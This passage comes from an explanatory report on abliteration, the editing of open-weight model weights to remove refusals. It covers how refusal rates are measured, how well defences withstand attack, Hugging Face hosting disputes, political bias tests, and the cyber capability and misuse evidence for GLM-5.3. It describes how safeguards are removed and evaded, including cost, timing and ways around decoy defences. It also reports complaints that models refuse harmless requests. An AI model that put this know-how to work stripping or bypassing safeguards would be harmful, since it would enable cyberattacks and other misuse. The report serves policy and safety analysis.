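All these percentages depend on what counts as a refusal. The two usual checks, searching for stock phrases and having a separate model judge the response, can give very different results.

For the eight public copies, a phrase search of the full answers counted 22.9% as refusals, while Young's main judge counted 6.4%. The counts differ partly because an altered model may comply and then warn that something is illegal or harmful, which a phrase search can mistake for a refusal. When the search covered only the opening of each answer, the two methods agreed on average across Young's own edited models, but for individual models they still differed by about 7 points in either direction.

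Young had no human labels to show which method was right, but Agnihotri and colleagues had two people each label the same 200 answers, and the two agreed on 195. ChatGPT-5's labels had a correlation of 0.98 with theirs, while a phrase search reached about 0.75 and one smaller open-weight judge had a negative correlation. The hardest cases were mixed answers, such as a cautious opening followed by real help. These results support using strong models as judges, but the answers came from only ten requests.

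A second problem is that a model can stop refusing and still give useless answers. Murphy and colleagues produced one version of the DeepSeek model that refused only 1.7% of requests and scored over 93% for harmfulness. These automatic measures made it look like the most successful attack, better than the version they reported, but when they read its answers, they found that the quality had fallen significantly and the model had stopped reasoning.

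Young's results show that judgements of harm can be uncertain. Of the main edited models' answers that the judge did not count as refusals, one automatic classifier labelled 75.1% harmful and another labelled 55.8%. Most answers also hit a length limit, so the classifiers often received only the beginning of a reply.

For the public copies, the equivalent figures were 80.5% and 66.7%. These figures and the copies' nearly unchanged capability scores make it unlikely that most of their answers were useless. But none of these measures shows whether the instructions in the answers would work. This matters particularly for the defence that feeds false answers to attackers, because a refusal count would record it as a complete failure even when it worked as intended.

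### How much a safeguard has to withstand

Part of the disagreement about lasting safeguards is over how much effort by an attacker they should withstand. Ordinary refusal training works reasonably well against someone who downloads an original model and asks it for something harmful, but it works badly against someone willing to edit the weights. In Young's study, the search for an edit to a mid-sized model took less than two hours on a single high-end processor.

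Most users never have to defeat a safeguard themselves, because they can download a copy of the model from someone who already has. A defence therefore has to withstand the most capable person willing to publish the result, even if the people it aims to stop have no technical skill. It could still be worth having if it delayed that copy by months instead of days, or made the copy noticeably less useful. Filtering the training data may make the attack harder, since an attacker would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model. However, a user who already has the material can sometimes include it in a request instead.

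The other disagreement is about whether a defence will hold against people who know how it works. An attacker with the weights can study them and try again as often as necessary without the developer seeing the failed attempts. Aliases and decoys seem especially exposed because they are meant to mislead a particular method of finding the refusal signal. An attacker who has read about them can use another method or make an edit that doesn't depend on finding the signal.

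Young recommends testing such defences against edits of that second kind, and cites research in which small changes to an attack reversed the conclusion about whether a safeguard was durable. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes a newer defence against abliteration, lists for each earlier defence the attacks its developers tried against it. A result such as 10% or 18% applies to the attacks on such a list, and people who publish altered models can try others.

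## Whether refusal-removed models should be hosted and shared

When a safeguard inside the weights fails, the sites that host altered models could still limit their spread. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to Stokel-Walker's (2026) article for the news site Transformer, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. People on both sides of the hosting dispute mostly agree that these models will answer almost anything, but they disagree about how much a public copy adds to what people could already do and who should decide what a model refuses.

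### The case for sharing

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the program that automated abliteration, says the edit does not make a model malicious. "It turns a model into an answering machine," he told Stokel-Walker. "That's it." Weidmann calls trained refusals "censorship". In WYSU's NPR story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), he compares a model to a search engine, which criminals also use.

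Weidmann's larger objection is to the power of a few companies to decide which questions their models will answer, which he says creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent. Someone can accept this argument and still expect altered models to help some criminals, because his claim is that concentrated control would be worse.

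Others want control over software that they run themselves. Vonk (2026), a blogger who often recommends running models at home, points out in *Open weights, no brakes* that nobody can take away, reprice or quietly change a model on someone else's machine. Abliteration extends that control to refusals. Vonk also acknowledges that the same independence is a problem when the model is good at building cyberattacks.

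A more everyday complaint is that models refuse harmless requests. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers said it declined innocent questions about cybersecurity and biology. Wright considers removing safeguards altogether a reckless response. Some people who worry about altered models still see uses for them. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that they can help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a US counterterrorism research consortium, said police might use one to simulate terrorist attacks.

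Researchers also need altered models to study refusal and to estimate what a model could do if someone misused it. Large companies can make their own, so small teams benefit more from public copies like the ones Young tested.

### Political censorship

The censorship argument is especially strong for Chinese models. China requires public AI services to "adhere to the core socialist values" and forbids content that would undermine national unity. A user in Taiwan might therefore install an uncensored Chinese model, hoping for a franker account of Taiwan's status or the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

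Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, tested whether abliteration provides one. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature who also teaches at National Taiwan University, compared two models, Bolt from the US company Nvidia and a Qwen model, with abliterated copies that other people had published. Each model judged pairs of opposing statements, one consistent with Taiwan's position and the other with Beijing's. Ko presented the pairs in English, in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and in the simplified characters used in mainland China. A score of +1 meant a model always sided with Taiwan, and −1 meant it always sided with Beijing.

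On Taiwan's status, the original Bolt scored 0.58 in traditional characters, 0.57 in English and only 0.05 in simplified characters. For the same sentence, it affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic with a probability of 0.91 in simplified characters and 0.06 in traditional ones. Abliteration changed Bolt's scores by at most 0.06.

The edit had a larger effect on Qwen, removing every refusal on the events of 1989 and raising the scores by 0.21 to 0.34. But the altered Qwen's answers in both scripts and in English still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic.

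This is probably because the bias comes from a model's training text. Ko examined 740,000 Chinese web documents and found that passages about Taiwan in simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as those in traditional characters. Removing a refusal direction adds no other text to balance this. A four-sentence instruction before each conversation worked far better, raising the altered Qwen's scores to between 0.93 and 0.97.

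Ko has a political stake in the subject and tested only two pairs of heavily compressed models. However, a before-and-after comparison of the same model doesn't depend on which side is right about Taiwan. The results partly support the censorship argument, since the edit helps users who want Qwen to discuss 1989 at all, but users who expect a neutral account may not get one.

The edit can also change behaviour other than refusal. Abliteration made Bolt more likely to say "yes" to statements on both sides. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) describes side effects in a task with no refusals, in which original and altered models predicted whether 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall each week. Someone who only wants fewer refusals may therefore get a model that also makes different decisions.

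### The case for limits

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves. But he told Stokel-Walker that offering the finished models to everyone is different, and called them "a natural magnet for the bad guys". On this view, a host is responsible for the extra people it reaches, who may lack the skill or patience to alter a model themselves.

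George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, is more worried about how capable the models have become. At a conference in November 2026, he warned that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails". He later told Transformer that abliterated models were "certainly problematic". CrowdStrike sells protection against cyberattacks, so Kurtz has a commercial interest in the subject.

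In late April 2026, NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, called the demonstration frightening and said people could use such software to destroy lives and build weapons of mass destruction. He also described the software as available on "kind of the black market". WYSU corrected this in its story, since people can get the models and the tools that make them from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are ordinary public websites.

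Hunter said some abliterated models respond to violent plans with cheerful encouragement, which he fears could push an isolated person further towards violence. His concern applies even if a model's instructions are inaccurate, which matters because a demonstration that a model will answer doesn't show that its instructions work.

Andrew Arditi, whose research first described the refusal direction, doesn't fit neatly on either side. "I honestly feel a bit torn," he told Stokel-Walker.

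### What Hugging Face allows

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker notes that someone who removes a model's safeguards hasn't necessarily designed it for an attack. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of uncensored models and cybercrime, however, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) treat uploading such models as a violation of the policy. They also say that Hugging Face acts against these models only when users report them.

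In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered copy of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The copy's name described it as abliterated "for offensive cyber". Another abliterated copy of GLM-5.3 from the same account stayed up. Its name did not include that phrase, and users must accept a page of conditions to access it. The account's owner reports that this copy refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

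This might suggest that Hugging Face objects to the advertising more than to the missing refusals, but it hasn't applied even that rule consistently. In November, Stokel-Walker found a GLM-5.3 copy from a different account still available and advertised as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its makers reported that it had produced working ransomware in tests.

Stokel-Walker also names a huihui-ai collection called "CyberStrike-OffSec" among the models marketed for offensive cyberattacks. "OffSec" is short for offensive security, which includes attacks companies pay for to find weaknesses in their own systems. The title alone doesn't show whether the collection breaks the policy, but it makes it harder to describe these models as merely general-purpose chatbots with fewer refusals.

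Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left others. It has publicly supported open-weight models in general. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports that in July 2026 it endorsed an open letter by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Huang argued that open weights give startups and universities access to advanced models and let a wide community of researchers work on safeguards. Nvidia later bought Hugging Face, which gives Huang a direct interest in how the site applies its rules.

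### US policy and licences

US federal policy leaves most of these decisions to the host. In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework for the biggest US developers to submit new models for a safety check before release. It exempts open-source models, and Wright reports that no other federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models. Someone who publishes an abliterated copy therefore has no federal duty to keep the original's refusals. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called it "alarming" that companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation.

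Licences don't necessarily forbid people from removing a model's refusals and sharing the result. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That licence lets anyone alter and republish the work if they keep the copyright notice and licence text, and it doesn't mention safeguards.

Other licences restrict how people may use a model, which gives the original developer grounds to object when someone breaks the terms. Lin and colleagues studied the open-source models behind a group of uncensored web applications and found that the applications used at least 25.5% of the models in ways that broke their licences. This suggests that many application makers ignore the terms.

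### How much danger removal adds

GLM-5.3 is the best test of whether removing refusal makes a capable model more dangerous. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered the model risky enough to delay releasing its weights by two weeks while selected security partners tested it.

Anthropic then studied the released model, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks without human help. In a test using known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, according to Vonk. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for public release, succeeded in 56. In a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 completed 4%, Mythos Preview 6%, and GLM-5.3's predecessor none.

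Anthropic's researchers also made an abliterated version. The original scored about 90% on three public tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and the abliterated version scored 3%, 2% and 12%. Wright reports that the edit did not significantly reduce the model's capability. Vonk puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200.

These results show that someone can turn a model with serious attack skills into one that rarely refuses, at a price many criminals could afford. But a published copy mainly adds convenience and reliability, because the original model already had the skills and its safeguards were weak. Fasano and colleagues got past those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, including abliteration.

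Reliability matters most when a model works through a long task by itself. A model that randomly declined one step in ten, and stopped whenever it declined, would finish a 20-step task only about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). A model that never declined would not stop for that reason. Its real advantage would be smaller, because an attacker could restart the original model or rephrase the request, but it would still save the attacker work.

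Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and its researchers report that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. But their account of GLM-5.3's abilities has some independent support from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had already described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

The danger is much smaller for most of the models people download from huihui-ai. Its popular models are small, whereas GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and would take up roughly 200 gigabytes even when compressed. Experiments in Young's review also showed that altered models often fail at the harmful tasks they attempt.

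That reassurance may not last, because open-weight models keep improving, and removing refusals from a more capable model is more dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open-weight models match closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier on cyber tasks. For most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months.

### Evidence of misuse

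There is plenty of evidence that people build harmful applications with uncensored models. Lin and colleagues found that 52 of 188 web-based AI applications used such models, as did another 229 open-source applications on GitHub. Most of the GitHub applications offered uncensored chat, but some of the web applications helped with hacking or malicious code. The researchers also found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users taught newcomers to build cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots.

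These numbers, like 10a Labs' finding that a quarter of applications were explicitly malicious, are based on counts of products and don't measure how many people were harmed. An application for writing malware may never produce a working attack. Sexual role-play involving children, which Lin and colleagues also found, is different because the output itself is harmful.

The researchers' total of 11,598 uncensored models includes some that never had safeguards to remove, such as the original Mistral-7B, which had over 19 million downloads. The researchers confirmed that all 84 models they checked at random were uncensored, but that doesn't mean someone had removed refusals from all of them.

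There is much less evidence of harm done. NPR describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower, and a cybercrime forum where someone recommended an abliteration tool to a user who wanted help with scam calls. Both cases show harmful intent, but NPR does not describe an attack or scam that followed.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has used the lack of known attacks to argue against banning open models. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October 2026, more than a month after its release. This is some evidence against a sudden wave of major attacks, but it is weaker evidence about smaller crimes or attacks that take longer to prepare.

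It is also hard to know which model an attacker used. Anthropic can examine requests to Claude. According to Wright, over eight months it detected several attempts to use Claude to help develop biological weapons or software for conventional weapons. Nobody has comparable records for copies that run on private computers, so misuse of those copies could be more common than the public record suggests.

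### What takedowns could achieve

The loss of one account may change little. The redistributor Triangle104 had published 936 repackaged copies, about 11% of those in 10a Labs' survey, mostly of models whose descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". Its profile and models have since disappeared from Hugging Face. Without them, the survey would still contain 7,228 copies, or about two for every original. Another redistributor, mradermacher, repackaged the same kinds of models and had published three times as many copies as Triangle104.

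Taking a model down from one site can also leave copies on others. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to other leading platforms. In November 2026, a security researcher found five Hugging Face models that carried a hidden Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of a computer. The largest campaign involved two models advertised as "uncensored". Hugging Face disabled all five after 2,428 downloads, but one copy was still on Ollama, according to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026).

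For reasons like these, an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments focus on securing computer systems instead. Weidmann is already preparing to keep his program available if sites such as Hugging Face remove abliterated models. People can also get altered models through paid services. Wright reports that the startup Abliteration launched an altered GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026 for what the company calls offensive cyber work.

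But a takedown can be useful even if the model can still be found, because it may deter people who would use an altered model only if it were easy to get. 10a Labs' own figures offer some support for this. New GitHub applications using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise sped up in mid-2025, as Ollama became easier to build on and before automated abliteration greatly increased the supply of models. This timing doesn't prove that convenience caused the growth, but it suggests that removing models from the easiest places to get them could reduce casual use.

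Takedowns would probably create more difficulty for people seeking the largest altered models than for those seeking the small ones that account for most of huihui-ai's pulls. Schwartz says that someone with a $400 laptop can now remove a model's safeguards, so a determined user may be able to replace a deleted small model in little more than an evening. Replacing one the size of GLM-5.3 would take far more computing power and perhaps $1,200.
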